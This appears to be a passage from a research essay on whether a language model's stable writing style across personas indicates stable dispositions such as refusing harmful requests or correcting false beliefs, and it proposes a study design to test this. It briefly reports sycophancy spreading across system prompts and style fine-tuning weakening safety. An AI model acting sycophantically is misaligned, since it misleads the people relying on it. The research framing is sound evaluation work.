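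Refusals can change too. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model for a particular style, such as legal or news writing, can unintentionally make it less safe. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on differently worded refusals. One model was trained on refusals that all used the same stock phrase, followed by an explanation. Another was trained on the same explanations with 15 different phrasings of the refusal. The second model answered more of the harmless questions that looked harmful, but still fewer than a model trained on the explanations alone. Changing the wording was enough to change a disposition, although the experiment varied only the wording of refusals.

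These experiments connect style and conduct during training, but the inference is about what happens when a prompt changes a finished model's persona. Two habits can come from the same training and still respond differently to a prompt. A developer might use the same examples to train a model to write bold headings and to refuse dangerous requests, and a system prompt could then turn off the headings without affecting the refusals. Work on subliminal learning doesn't address this either, because researchers haven't tested the student models under personas.

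### Do rewards for one persona affect the others?

Supporters can also point out that training under one persona can affect the others, as OpenAI concluded after mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Honesty or deference may spread in the same way as this verbal tic. Zhao and colleagues found that sycophancy spread from one system prompt to others.

This makes it more plausible that training can give a model dispositions that hold across personas. But a recognisable style isn't a sign that training has done so. Base models already differ in their use of common words, so a network can have a fingerprint before any persona is rewarded. That fingerprint would persist even if each later reward had affected only the persona being rewarded.

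A habit with a known origin would be better evidence. If developers had rewarded a phrase under only one persona and it then appeared under others, they would know that the effect of this training had spread, and they would have some reason to suspect that conduct rewarded in the same sessions had spread too. They would still have to test the conduct, because a harmless phrase may spread to other personas more easily than a change in values. For example, a gentle nurse persona can mention a goblin and still be gentle, but not if it adopts a villain's indifference to suffering.

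### Using the fingerprint to look up a model's record

A fingerprint can also support a conclusion about dispositions indirectly. If a classifier identifies the model that wrote an anonymous text, an investigator can look up how that model behaved in earlier tests. This inference doesn't require any connection between function words and values. Similarly, Rowling's interviews and earlier books became relevant once readers knew that she was Galbraith.

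The method depends on how precisely the classifier identifies the model. Ko and colleagues attribute texts to families, and their GPT family runs from GPT-3 to GPT-6. The original GPT-3, from 2020, was not post-trained as an assistant, so its refusal record is weak evidence about its successors. If a family contained two equally common versions, one of which refused 95% of harmful requests and the other 60%, an investigator who knew only the family would estimate a refusal rate of 77.5%. Ko and colleagues' method was also much less accurate on later releases of the models, so the investigator might look up the wrong family.

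Fingerprints based on choices, such as the exam answers that Zhang and colleagues use, can help identify a line of models, but they don't measure how the model handles dangerous requests.

Even when the model is known, a record of its behavior in one setting may not apply in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in five contexts, collecting more than 1.2 million choices between two options. In the neutral context, the model received only the question. In the other four, it had to make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. None of the prompts assigned a persona.

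In one experiment, researchers asked language models six questions about pairs of countries, such as which had better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They then compared each model's choices on each question between every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. For one of the models, rewording the prompts and varying the sampling temperature had much smaller effects than changing the context.

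A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including some that involved saving lives. The models' broad priorities remained similar across contexts, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that valued one life in one region as much as two in another when given only the question could value it as much as about five when writing a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a safety guarantee from one setting offers limited assurance in another.

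A record of earlier tests is most useful if it comes from the same version of the model, in a similar setting and under a similar persona. An investigator who identified the model by its fingerprint could then use the record to predict its conduct, even if its dispositions changed completely from one persona to the next. This is the most practical way to infer dispositions from style, but it doesn't support the claim that a constant style shows constant dispositions, because the evidence about dispositions comes from the tests.

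### A study that could support the inference

To test that claim, researchers would have to measure style and a disposition under the same personas, then change one of them and observe the other. Each persona would need four versions of its prompt, as in this example for a ship's surgeon:

| | Conduct left open | Conduct specified |
|---|---|---|
| Style left open | "You are a ship's surgeon." | "You are a ship's surgeon who tells patients whatever they want to hear." |
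| Style specified | "You are a ship's surgeon. Write long sentences joined by 'and'." | Both instructions |

The study could proceed in six steps:

1. Choose several models with public weights and write prompts for about 40 personas, some of them close to the assistant and others far from it.
2. Score how fully each model adopts each persona.
3. Measure style on harmless questions, with a classifier that has trained on other personas.
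4. In separate conversations, measure one disposition, such as whether the model corrects a user's false belief.
5. Test whether the personas that change the style most also change the disposition most, comparing only personas that the models adopt to a similar degree.
6. Train copies of the models to change their style and measure the disposition again. Then train other copies to change the disposition and measure the style.

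Style and dispositions need to be measured in separate conversations because corrections and refusals contain stock phrases. A classifier given these phrases would measure the disposition as well as the style. The comparison also needs to use personas that the models adopt to a similar degree. A model that doesn't adopt a persona keeps both its style and its dispositions, so the two could seem connected merely because some personas had no effect.

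Researchers also need to test the disposition enough times to detect a change between personas. If the rate of corrections fell from 90% to 80% with 200 questions per persona, the drop would be about 2.8 times its standard error of 3.5 percentage points. With only eight questions per persona, the standard error would be about 18 points, and the researchers would probably miss the change.

The training in the last step would show whether style and conduct affect each other or only share a cause. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) analyses dispositions using diagrams called causal Bayes nets, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In such a diagram, a model's original training could have one arrow to its style and another to its conduct. Style and conduct would then vary together across models even if neither influenced the other. If researchers set the style themselves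 and the conduct also changes, the shared cause can't be the whole explanation.

The warmth experiment is a good template because it kept the content of the replies as constant as possible and included training in the opposite style. Researchers studying fingerprints would have to change less conspicuous features, for instance by rewriting replies to use "of", "but" and "upon" at another model's rates. They would also train the disposition separately, teaching the model to accept false beliefs while keeping the word frequencies the same. Both experiments would need control copies of the model trained on unaltered replies, since any further training could affect conduct.

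| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Style and disposition change together across personas, and training either one changes the other | A constant style is evidence of a constant disposition, for the models and personas tested |
| They change together across personas, but training one leaves the other alone | Style is an indirect indicator, which fails if something changes only one of them |
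| They change independently | A constant style is no evidence about the disposition |

The measurements would also replace the invented probabilities in the Bayesian example. Suppose the study covers 200 combinations of model and persona, and the disposition persists in 120 of them. If the style persists in 114 of those 120 and in 72 of the other 80, the probability of a constant style is 0.95 when the disposition persists and 0.90 when it doesn't, so a constant style is almost no evidence that the disposition persists. If the style persists in only 24 of the other 80, the second probability is 0.30, and a constant style would justify moderate confidence.
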